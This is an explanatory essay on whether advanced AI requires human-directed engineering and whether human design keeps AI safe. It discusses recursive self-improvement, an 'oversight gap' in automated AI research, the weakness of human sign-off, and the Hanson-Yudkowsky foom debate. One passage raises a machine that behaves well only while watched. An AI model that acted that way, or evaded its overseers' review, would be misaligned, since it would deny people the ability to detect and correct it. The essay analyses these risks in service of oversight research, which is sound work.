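# Must AI Systems Be Designed by Humans? The Case for Human-Directed Engineering and What Systems Built Without It Look Like

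## Where human choices enter the making of an AI system

People write the code for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, gather its data and decide what it is for. An automatic training process then sets the billions of numbers that determine how the system behaves. Researchers disagree about how far the human share of this work could shrink and whether human involvement keeps AI safe in the meantime.

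The disagreement matters for catastrophic risk, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides into human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. One of the routes it sketches from a hazardous AI process to such a catastrophe includes a failure to intervene effectively. If powerful AI cannot be built without people at every step, someone is always there who might notice trouble and stop, but people need not be present if machines can take the steps alone.

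That reasoning conflates two claims about human design input, meaning any choice by a person that fixes part of an AI system or of the process that produces it. The capability claim is that advanced AI ability requires accumulated, human-directed engineering. The check claim, which the psychologist Steven Pinker has defended, is that human design work prevents or catches dangerous properties before anyone uses the system.

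The capability claim and the check claim can each be true without the other. Every new model might need hundreds of skilled engineers to supply the layout, the data and the computers, yet those engineers might be unable to tell from the finished numbers what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation. Then the capability claim holds and the check claim fails. Or machines might be able to do all of the work, but a company could still insist that a person inspect each step, and the inspections might succeed. The capability claim, if true, would make human involvement permanent, because even a careless developer in a hurry could not do without people. If it is false, the human check lasts only as long as each developer is willing to pay for it.

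Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and having informed control over it. People can be indispensable to the process and still lack both. The paper calls the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap", and its authors think automation could widen or narrow it. If AI takes over routine coding, researchers could spend the time saved on review, and AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools) leave fuller logs than human colleagues do. But agents also produce more code and experiments than people can read, and researchers who give up hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

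### How a large model is made

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives a standard account of how developers make them. A neural network passes data through layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. The network's architecture is its fixed layout, meaning the number of layers and what connects to what. Nearly all the leading general-purpose models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input.

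Training changes the weights so as to improve a score, the objective. For a language model the basic objective is prediction of the next piece of text, and the quantity that training lowers is

L(w) = −Σ log p(next piece of text | the text before it, w)

where w stands for all the weights together and p is the probability that the network gave to whatever actually came next. Good predictions make L small. After each batch of text a learning rule shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces L:

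new w = old w − η · ∇L(old w)

The symbol ∇L is the slope of L with respect to each weight, and η is a step size. The rules used in practice are more elaborate but have the same form. A person chose L, η, the architecture and the source of the text, but the values of w came from training. Such a network is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes mainly from numbers adjusted in training rather than from rules somebody wrote. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, though no programmer wrote a description of either.

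Developers build an AI system in several stages, which often overlap. They first collect text, images and other data, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. They then pre-train a model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they train the base model further on selected examples, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may be based on people's preferences between answers, or on an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then build it into a product, with filters on its inputs and outputs and with "scaffolding", extra software that lets the model plan and use tools. They release the product,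 sometimes only inside the company, and continue to monitor and update it.

Human labour is spread very unevenly across the stages of development. Pre-training mostly uses data and computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as the highly labour-intensive stage, although artificially generated data has begun to reduce the work.

### The points of choice

There are nine places in this process where a person may choose, and for most of them researchers already have some automatic substitute.

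- The goal, or what the system should become good at. Usually a person decides. *RSI-Env* (2026), a test environment for agents that improve AI systems, has one setting in which the agent must pick the direction of improvement itself.
- The architecture. Researchers devised the transformer, but a program can also try out many layouts and keep the best. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, count this "neural architecture search" among the improvement loops already at work. It is an example of outer search: an automated process that looks for better architectures, learning rules or code in place of a human designer.
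- The learning rule, the formula that turns errors into changes of weight. Outer search can look for this too.
- The data. People collect, filter and label it, and models increasingly write it.
- The feedback or reward. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, describe human raters, automatic tests and AI judges as alternative sources.
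- The training environment, meaning the tasks or the simulated world in which a system practises. Some programs generate tasks pitched at the edge of what the learner can do.
- The code that runs everything. At one leading developer, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's own model had written more than 80% of newly merged code as of May 2026.
- Which version to keep. Training and search throw up many candidates, and either a person or a test score selects among them.
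- When to stop, and whether to release. A fixed budget can end a run. Release is the choice that people most often keep for themselves.

Some of these choices have much wider effects than others. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, distinguishes between engineering fast software, preparing data and designing algorithms. The chip limits how much faster software can get, and the gains from data are limited by a finite stock of human text and by diminishing returns. A better objective or learning rule changes how much ability each unit of computing power produces, and the gain carries over to every later training run. Handing that choice to a machine is therefore a bigger step than handing over some programming, even if the programming takes more working time.

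### Four degrees of involvement

People can be involved to very different degrees at each of these points. For the learning rule, a researcher may write the formula itself. Or the researcher may define only a score, such as the accuracy of a small network after an hour of training, and leave an outer search to find a formula that scores well. Someone who wrote neither the formula nor the score may only approve the winning formula before anyone uses it. Or the system may propose, test and adopt a rule with no person involved.

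The degree of human direction can differ from one choice to the next within the same system. One model can have an architecture that people drew up, a learning rule that an automated search found, training data that nobody has read, and a release that a committee approved. There is then no single answer to whether humans designed the model.

People wrote the search program and built the computer it ran on, and any AI system can be traced back to human work in this way. The capability claim is therefore trivially true if it only requires human involvement somewhere in a system's history. The question worth debating is whether human design input has to continue, and at which of the nine points.

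The settings in *RSI-Env* differ in how much of the goal they leave to the agent. In the first, the agent gets a named benchmark and feedback on its score, and only has to work out how to improve. Another setting gives it a broad area of ability with no benchmark, so it must define a concrete problem and find its own evidence of progress. The last lets the agent choose the area too. In every setting, though, the final evaluation is independent of the agent, and the environment and pool of resources stay fixed, so even the agent with the most freedom works within limits it did not set.

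These degrees of human involvement also differ in which problems a person can catch. Someone who designed a part knows why it has that form but may not know what the trained weights will do with it. Someone who set a goal knows what raises the score but may never learn how the search raised it. Someone who approves the result depends on the evidence they are given.

### The trouble with "human in the loop"

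Companies and regulators often cover all of this with one phrase, "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that a typical definition, human input "at some level", is too vague to mean anything in practice, but the phrase still gives an impression of safety. They trace the loop to the remote control of machines, where an operator receives information and sends back instructions. Most AI decision systems have no such return path. The systems with a real loop are those in which people give feedback during training, and Wilson and colleagues point out that nobody designed those loops for oversight. This matters for the check claim because a rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers is in a loop, but is supplying training data and has not been asked whether the model is safe.

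They also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies of decision systems, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was stronger than the people, adding the people lowered performance. Those studies measured performance on particular tasks, not the supervision of AI development. They are evidence against the assumption that a human presence automatically helps, but not against careful review.

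Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify a person's role more cleanly, by what happens if the person does nothing. If there is no output, the person is a gate, as when a machine acts only on approval. If the output goes ahead unless the person stops or changes it, the person is a switch, as when an operator has a few seconds to veto. An older scale of automation places these two roles next to each other, as if they differed only slightly. Baum and Laux reserve "in the loop" for gates and "on the loop" for switches, and they add a form of control in which people set limits beforehand and revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

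Baum and Laux write about systems in use, but their distinction extends easily to development. An engineer who must sign off each code change is a gate, and one who can reverse changes after reading a weekly log is a switch. Baum and Laux class a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as plain design, rather than as a gate or a switch. Much human design input is of this kind. Engineers settle an architecture before there is any behaviour to observe, so they can hardly use that choice to catch a fault that training introduces later.

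Even a required human approval may be a weak check. Baum and Laux stress that the person needs the capacity, information and authority to intervene, and that it matters whether the person forms a judgement independently of the machine or through it. A manager who approves an AI-run experiment after reading an AI-written summary can veto it but has very little independent evidence. To address this weakness, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes pacing development on evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building, which cannot be shown by counting the people involved.

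### Recursive self-improvement

If AI takes over enough of these choices, the result can be recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that makes AI, so that each round helps the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave the term a stricter sense, in which the system gets better at improving as well as at its tasks. The strictest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

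The definition of recursive self-improvement allows for human involvement, though the Gödel machine has left many readers picturing a single program editing itself alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a whole research operation, which may include human researchers. Current AI raises the productivity of research, research produces better AI, and some of the potential gain is realized. How well the loop closes depends on the operation as a whole. It can close well with many people present if they assess and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently, but slow human review can hold it back. The presence of people working in a laboratory therefore doesn't show that recursive improvement is absent, or that anyone is checking the work.

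Liu and colleagues write a round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

X is the thing being improved, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. The subscript k counts the versions. As long as I stays the same, this is repeated optimisation, however good X becomes. Recursion begins when I also changes and the revised improver makes later versions. Even then, someone has to show that the new improver produces larger gains than the old one did.

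### How the 2026 surveys sort the field

Their survey sorts systems by what improves and where the feedback comes from. The target may be a single output, the model's weights, the surrounding software, the environment or the improver. The feedback may come from people, direct results such as passed tests, AI judges, or criteria that themselves evolve. The two questions are independent, so human raters could in principle guide a change to the improver, and a fully automatic test can guide the correction of a single answer.

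*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in a similar way, but its second criterion is who validates each improvement. A person may review every change, an automatic signal may do the routine judging while people audit the results and control deployment, or the system may validate and apply its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the second group. The rarest and most consequential case is a system that also rewrites its own definition of "better". The papers are a sample classified by a single annotator, and work from company laboratories is included only if it was published, so the collection is a poor guide to the most advanced practice.

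The labels are also used inconsistently. Chen and colleagues call their middle group "human-on-the-loop", even though people control deployment in that group. Baum and Laux treat a compulsory sign-off as a gate, and so classify it as "in the loop". Both usages are defensible, because the person is optional for each small change but necessary for the release. But a reader who sees only the label can't tell which choice it describes.

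*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) instead uses a five-level scale by Duan and colleagues that runs from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats the persistence of changes, the range of what can change and the closure of the loop as separate dimensions that need not rise together. Separate dimensions fit the nine points of choice better because a system might keep every change permanently while a person approves each one, and a single scale has no obvious level for that combination.

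None of these schemes shows who chose the goal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both of their axes take the objective as given, and so cannot measure whether it is still the right one. They split setting a research direction into two problems, verifying that a result is good and deciding beforehand what deserves evaluation. Better automatic tests may help with the first. The second is part of what researchers call "research taste", judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing or trusting. Anthropic says people have the advantage in research taste for now.

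## The argument that advanced capability needs human-directed engineering

If people kept their advantage in research taste for good, the capability claim would be true, because somebody would always have to decide what to try next. Most defences of the claim start much further back, with a view of what intelligence consists of. Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. Many parts: advanced ability consists of many different skills and a great deal of knowledge.
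2. Separate discovery: no single method yields all of these, so developers have to find each one separately.
3. Guided search: finding them takes a search directed by understanding, because blind trial and error would take far too long.
4. Humans only: only people can direct such a search.

Together, the four premises imply that advanced AI cannot arrive without human-directed engineering, but the conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them is false. This argument is a reconstruction. The economist Robin Hanson, the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and François Chollet, and Pinker have each supplied parts of it, usually while arguing about something else, such as how fast AI will improve.

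### Does ability consist of many parts?

Pinker states the many-parts premise most plainly in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 extract from one of his books. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", software modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain areas. People have gadgets for finding food, winning friends and bringing up children. A computer might have one for recognising faces and one for simulating the climate, which no human can simulate, but none for charming a mate. Pinker also argues that nobody can calculate the state of the world from the laws of physics, so anyone who wants to understand it must study one domain at a time, forming explanations and testing them. A faster processor can't replace those tests, and even the whole internet contains a finite amount of data.

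Hanson reaches much the same view from economics. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he describes intelligence as a large stock of tools, none of them fully general. Most of the value of ordinary tools comes from specialised ones, and he sees no reason why mental tools should differ. He says academic subjects encourage people to look for a simple essence, whereas living things and industrial economies improved through many small changes. He doubted that researchers could yet reproduce everything an insect does, even with comparable hardware, because an insect's intelligence lies in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, a forecast that now looks wrong.

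Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* makes a more specific version of this argument. It divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have barely explored the signals. It proposes that evolution probably gave the brain many highly specific training signals, which teach different regions of the cortex what the animal needs to know. If so, much of the variety in a brain comes from these signals. This is still a proposal about brains, and a machine might reach similar ability in a cruder way.

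The many-parts premise is probably true, but a system can have many parts that nobody worked out one by one, as with the edge and face detectors in an image network. Pinker's evidence for a stronger reading of the premise was that the AI systems of the 2010s were "idiot savants", each limited to the problem its makers had set up; a game-playing program floundered if someone changed the scoring slightly. Language models made that evidence obsolete. Hanson acknowledged this in *Foom Update*, a later post on his blog, noting that fairly simple architectures with very large datasets had performed impressively on a wide range of tasks.

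### Must developers find each part separately?

Lenat spent decades testing the separate-discovery premise in practice. His early programs used rules of thumb to search for new ideas. The best known, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules, and it won game tournaments with tactics that human players had overlooked. But these programs stalled after making promising discoveries at first. Lenat concluded that they had too little knowledge. He thought a program would learn faster with a broad base of everyday knowledge, which people would have to supply.

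Lenat began the Cyc project in late 1984 to give programs common sense. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) complained that large programs took too much manpower to write and were brittle when they met problems their builders had not foreseen. They proposed writing out common sense as logical statements that a program could reason with. Lenat (1995) reported that Cyc was nearing the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and he had very high hopes for the next ten years. More than two decades into the project, in *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat still blamed AI's failures on the absence of "the millions of pieces of general knowledge we all share".

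Cyc grew to about 25 million logical statements and attracted paying customers, but today's leading language models work without it. Lenat was right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of background knowledge, but wrong that people had to enter it piece by piece. Developers now train models on a large share of everything people have written, and the models learn a great deal of that knowledge from the single objective of predicting text. Hardly any of the people who wrote the text were designing an AI system when they did. The human design input lies in choosing and filtering the text.

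In a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, Chollet gave a mathematical reason for expecting separate discovery. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet infers that general intelligence does not exist and that a problem-solver makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his own research institute, MIRI.

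The theorem is correct, but "all possible problems" includes worlds without any pattern at all, where experience is useless. Yudkowsky shows what changes in a world with patterns by comparing rules for predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is the best possible rule for a coin with exactly that bias and a poor one for most others. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no opinion about the bias, and after M heads and N tails it gives

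P(next flip is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two thirds. With the 73% coin, it comes close to the specialised rule within a couple of hundred flips, and it copes equally well with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. It misses other patterns, such as strict alternation between heads and tails, where its estimate settles near one half while a person soon predicts every flip. So some learners handle more real-world patterns than others, and a more general learner can predict almost as well as a specialised one. Chollet would need to show that real problems have too little in common for one learner to handle, which the theorem does not prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the appeal to the theorem "not a promising sign", although he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay.

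### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about separate discovery for years, on a shared blog in 2008, in person in 2011 and in further essays up to 2013. They focused on "foom", Yudkowsky's scenario in which a single AI improves itself over weeks or hours until it far surpasses everything else. Whether this was plausible depended on what AI lacked. Yudkowsky thought it lacked a few deep insights into architecture, perhaps ten, perhaps only one or two. Hanson thought it lacked "content", his word for the accumulated facts, skills and working habits of a civilisation. He argued that ordinary people would outcompete a group of humans with better brains who were left in a forest without that inheritance. Yudkowsky replied that other animals had had millions of years longer to accumulate content and had still lost to humans, because the animals lacked the architecture to build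 it up.

Hanson also argued that progress rarely comes in large lumps. He told AI Impacts that citations follow a similar distribution in every academic field, with the few most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share of the total. The best locomotives improved over time mostly through small gains, with an occasional larger one. Big ideas also need many small ones around them before they work. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

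In 2023 one person read the debate's roughly 700 pages and graded the predictions that could by then be checked against events. Hanson scored slightly higher, but other readers disputed the grading.

| Point at issue | The scorer's verdict | A commenter's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Is hand-entered knowledge, as in Cyc, a promising route? (Hanson yes, Yudkowsky no) | Yudkowsky | None of note |
| Will AI systems converge on similar designs and exchange what they have learned? (Hanson yes, Yudkowsky no) | Hanson | Yudkowsky was right, because developers mostly retrain models and reuse little |
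| Do algorithms matter far more than computing power? (Yudkowsky yes, Hanson no) | Hanson | Researchers in 2008 could have gone a long way on their own hardware with today's papers |
| Does AI need humanity's accumulated knowledge? (Hanson yes, Yudkowsky no) | Too unclear to call | Hanson was right, because the leading systems depend on imitating people |
| Will a few big insights be enough? (Yudkowsky yes, Hanson no) | Hanson, on one reading | GPT-4 added mainly computing power to GPT-3, with very few new ideas |

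Yudkowsky thinks reality went further in his direction than he had been willing to argue, with systems such as GPT-3 turning out to be more general and simpler in architecture than he had expected. The scorer searched the debate for the prediction Yudkowsky had in mind but could not find it in that form. One commenter still sided with Yudkowsky and read Hanson as predicting that AI would need custom engineering for each skill.

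Both men can cite the language model as evidence because it combines a simple architecture with a vast amount of human content. The simplicity matters more for the capability claim. If one architecture and one basic objective produce skill at translation, programming and law, developers did not have to discover each skill separately. Hanson conceded in *Foom Update* that the new systems "suggest a substantial influence of architecture", though not obviously a bigger one than in earlier AI. He still found foom unlikely, because these systems had done practically nothing to improve themselves.

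His case that progress accumulates through small innovations is stronger, but it doesn't show that humans must make them. If progress takes thousands of minor improvements and few strokes of genius, an automated process that proposes and tests such improvements becomes more useful.

### Evolution as a counterexample

One objection to the guided-search premise is that natural selection produced the human brain without any understanding. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that since evolution produced human intelligence, people can probably do so too before long.

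*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments. The first is that evolution, a blind process, produced intelligence, so the problem is not terribly difficult and engineers will solve it by some method. The second is that engineers could get similar results by running an evolutionary search on fast enough computers. Only the second challenges the claim that advanced capability needs human-directed engineering, because the first still has engineers directing the work.

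Both arguments assume that evolution had a reasonable chance of producing intelligence, and the fact that it did so on Earth is poor evidence for that. Whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every intelligent species that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced it. This is an observation selection effect, since there are no observers on the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence.

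How much damage the effect does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. One of them discovers that she is in a room numbered 1 to 10. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption she reasons as if she were a random member of the group that exists. Heads would certainly have put her in such a room, and tails would have done so with probability 1/100, so

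P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 1/100) = 100/101

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, she should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before she learns her room number, this makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads, which cancels the other factor and returns her to even odds.

The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will hesitate to accept so strong a conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the existence of humans is not evidence for whether intelligence evolves easily or rarely, so we need evidence that the selection effect does not distort.

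Some of that evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants, on separate branches, are also highly intelligent. Selection effects give no reason to expect these repeated origins, so the route from simple nervous systems to fairly sophisticated ones cannot have required extraordinary luck at each stage. But the common ancestor might itself have been a fluke, or octopus intelligence might be a kind that never scales up to the human level.

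The timing of evolution also gives evidence about how many unlikely steps intelligence required. Suppose someone has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. In the successful runs, the hard locks all seem to take about equally long, whatever their difficulty, and the time left at the end is about as long as one hard lock took. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of roughly 5.5 billion, which suggests about five hard steps. In one model with seven, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. By the same reasoning, there was at most one hard step in the six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated. Hundreds of lucky accidents are therefore very unlikely, though a few extremely improbable ones remain possible. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens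 the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it.

The cost of repeating the search is a bigger obstacle. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10^25: some 10^24 in insects, and the rest an allowance for other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second. To squeeze a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than nature:

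10^25 neurons × 10^3 operations per second × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second

The estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the model of the neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, and a century of growth at that pace would only just raise the supercomputer's figure to 10^31, the bottom of the range.

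Engineers could avoid much of this work because evolution did not select only for intelligence. Much of the selection came from contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Shulman and Bostrom think a well-planned search might reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to tell which.

Each of those shortcuts, however, depends on someone understanding which ability to select for, which environment to use, and which tests to set. Evolution produced advanced capability without guidance, so the guided-search premise is false as a claim about what is possible. It survives as a practical claim that a developer who can't run a search across a planet for a billion years needs guidance to finish in time.

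### Byrnes on who will write the learning algorithm

Modern training is already an automated search, so the practical question is how much of an AI system developers will leave to that search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes thinks that developers of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-level ability) will write the most important part themselves. He distinguishes an outer algorithm, which does the searching, from the inner algorithm it finds. When researchers train a program to play Pac-Man, the learning rule is the outer algorithm and the trained player is the inner one. In nature, evolution was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one.

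Byrnes rejects a specific forecast in which people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. In this forecast, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so nobody understands how the inner one learns, and the inner algorithm is then an AGI that needs no further help from the outer one. Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, which puts the engineers in the role of evolution. A lifetime of learning then corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model.

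He argues partly from precedent. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed generations of aircraft. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms through ordinary research, leaving at most a few settings to automatic search.

He also has a principled reason for this division of work. Automated design suits an algorithm that takes little compute to run, so that a search can try it millions of times, and that is too complicated for anyone to write by hand. A program that labels photographs meets both conditions, and it is complicated because it has to capture the shapes and colours of everything in the world. Learning algorithms meet neither condition, because they can run for weeks on a supercomputer and they rest on a few simple principles, such as the expectation that what has happened before will happen again.

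The time needed to evaluate each candidate also limits how much information an outer search gets. Suppose each candidate has to learn about the world from scratch before anyone can judge it, and that this takes weeks or months. Over a realistic project, the search would then get perhaps a few dozen bits of feedback, enough to adjust some settings but far too little to invent a new way of learning. Programmers would study the last result and form a hypothesis while waiting for the next one.

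Finally, Byrnes expects an algorithm found by search to run orders of magnitude slower than one written by a programmer. For example, a search inside a large neural network might find a procedure for sorting a list, but it would have to build the procedure out of matrix multiplications. A programmer who knew that the system needed to sort would use the chip's fast built-in comparisons.

Readers disputed several of these steps. One estimated the slowdown at well under tenfold, since developers can pick an architecture that suits the hardware and let training make use of it. Others cited GPT-3, which could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, seemingly through a learning algorithm that training found and no human wrote. Byrnes accepted that description in a sense but doubted that such a model could keep building knowledge indefinitely without further training. Another critic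 cited computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power tend to beat built-in human knowledge. Byrnes replied that all of Sutton's successful examples are learning algorithms that people wrote.

The most telling exchange concerned a 2021 experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search found temporal-difference learning, a standard method that people had already invented. Byrnes calculated that the search contributed at most 104 bits, a single formula, to a system that otherwise needed thousands of lines of human code. The search made a real discovery, but within a space of candidates that the researchers had deliberately made wide enough to include known methods.

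Lehman (2025), commenting on a study by Oh and colleagues, reports that their outer search found learning algorithms that outperformed a number of human-designed ones, including on some tests it had not encountered before. This weakens Byrnes's argument from precedent, made in 2021, when he said he knew of no radical search of this kind with leading results. His point about frames holds up better. In Lehman's view, the main conceptual advance was a new way of expressing the core of a learning algorithm, which people devised and which defined the space to search. Lehman does not think the work brings AI design without human guidance within reach.

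### Can only people direct the search?

Even if Byrnes is right on every point, he has shown only that understanding works better than blind search. His engineer has the advantage because she can look at a failed run, think of a reason for the failure and test it. According to Fortune (2026), older automated methods tend to rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while an AI agent can read research papers and develop hypotheses about what to change. An agent that does this well has the same kind of advantage as Byrnes's engineer.

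Chollet's essay comes closest to arguing that advanced capability needs human-directed engineering. He locates human ability mainly outside the brain, in language, books, computers and institutions. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have achieved little by modern standards, and a clever person raised alone in the jungle is, in his words, "but a hairless ape". No individual could build an AI from nothing. Civilisation does it, through the work of countless people over a very long time. Chollet argues that a future AI will be no more able than an individual person to design something greater than itself. It will contribute to civilisation, which will go on improving AI at its usual pace.

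Yudkowsky objects that this would follow only if no single agent could ever outdo the combined efforts of humanity, and chess computers had already disproved that. He also recalls a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated online, to argue that many brains joined by slow speech do not add up to one much better brain. In reply to Chollet's claim that brains were never the bottleneck in designing AI, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but have ordinary computers. He suggests that experiments would hold them back, so progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still be an enormous change. The fiftyfold figure is a guess, and chess is a much tidier problem than research. But Chollet needs to explain why designing AI is unlike the tasks at which machines have already overtaken civilisation,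 and MIRI is right that he does not.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding defends a position close to Chollet's. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he argues that a whole system of tools builds each new tool, and that human ingenuity is only one component of that system. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, which uses its chips to help design the next ones but whose growth still slowed. If a million times as many agents were writing software, chip production and energy would soon become the constraint.

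These are good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion, but they do not support the humans-only premise and may even count against it. If most of the ability to design AI comes from libraries, compilers, laboratories and chip factories, then an AI with access to them would have most of that ability. Chollet and Vinding show that such an AI would depend on civilisation's tools, but not that it would need people to decide how to use them.

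### What theory can settle

Theoretical argument is most effective against the strongest form of the humans-only premise. Human researchers are physical systems produced by a blind process, and none of these writers identifies any part of directing research that only such a system could do. Experiments must determine whether actual AI systems can direct research, and at which of the nine points of choice. Evolution also shows that the guided-search premise is not a law, but how much good planning can reduce the search required remains open. Shulman and Bostrom could not narrow the possible reduction to within twenty orders of magnitude, and further reasoning about the evolution of animals such as octopuses will not do so.

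On the question of separate discovery, theory can only refute a bad proof. The no-free-lunch theorem is compatible with a general learner in a world with patterns, but it does not establish how far one learner will get in this world or how many human ideas it needs built in. Researchers can find out by removing those ideas and measuring how much capability the system loses.

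## The argument that human design keeps AI safe, and the reply that trained systems are not designed

Removing human ideas from a system and measuring what it loses would test the capability claim but not the check claim. Defenders of the check claim mostly argue by comparing AI systems to cars, aircraft and bridges.

### Pinker's argument from ordinary engineering

In his Popular Science extract, Pinker describes AI as a technology like any other, "developed incrementally, designed to satisfy multiple conditions, tested before it is implemented", and then continually adjusted for safety. On this account, a dangerous property would have to get past people several times. Pinker calls the familiar disaster stories self-refuting. They depend on people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and on a machine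 that can rewire brains but can't work out what a request meant. He regards balancing conflicting goals and understanding a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence, not as separate features that engineers could forget to install.

He also argues that a designed mind need not have the drives of an evolved one. Human intelligence comes with a taste for dominance because natural selection is a competition, but a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

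In a 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker also credits institutions with making technology safer. Governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and change designs, and death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95% from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. He complains that people who fear AI ignore this history.

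The accident figures are impressive, but engineers improved safety by learning from accidents. This worked because society survived each one and engineers could usually trace the fault to a part and change it. Pinker assumes that AI is similar, in that designers can state the conditions they want, a test will reveal whether the system meets them, and the system will have only the motives somebody gave it.

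### Brooks on experience and LeCun on guardrails

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, relies more on time to adapt than on design. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), he objects to Hollywood plots that add one superintelligence to an otherwise unchanged world. He argues that less intelligent and less belligerent machines would appear long before any that wanted to get rid of us, and merely grumpy or annoying ones before those. He expects challenges to emerge gradually, with people adjusting the machines and their surroundings along the way.

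This works if bad traits appear early, in a mild and visible form, and if what fixes a weak machine also fixes a strong one. People would not see those traits in a machine that behaves well only while they are watching. Brooks was also writing when machine learning needed custom code, data and learning structures for every new problem, so people had to prepare each ability before a machine acquired it. Language models no longer need that preparation for each ability.

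Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, agrees with Pinker about motives. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to a wish to dominate. He has also proposed a way to build safety in. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, describes a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions. It turns what it perceives into an internal description of the world, s₀. A learned "world model", W, then predicts how each possible action a would change that description, and the system searches for the cheapest sequence of actions. In symbols:

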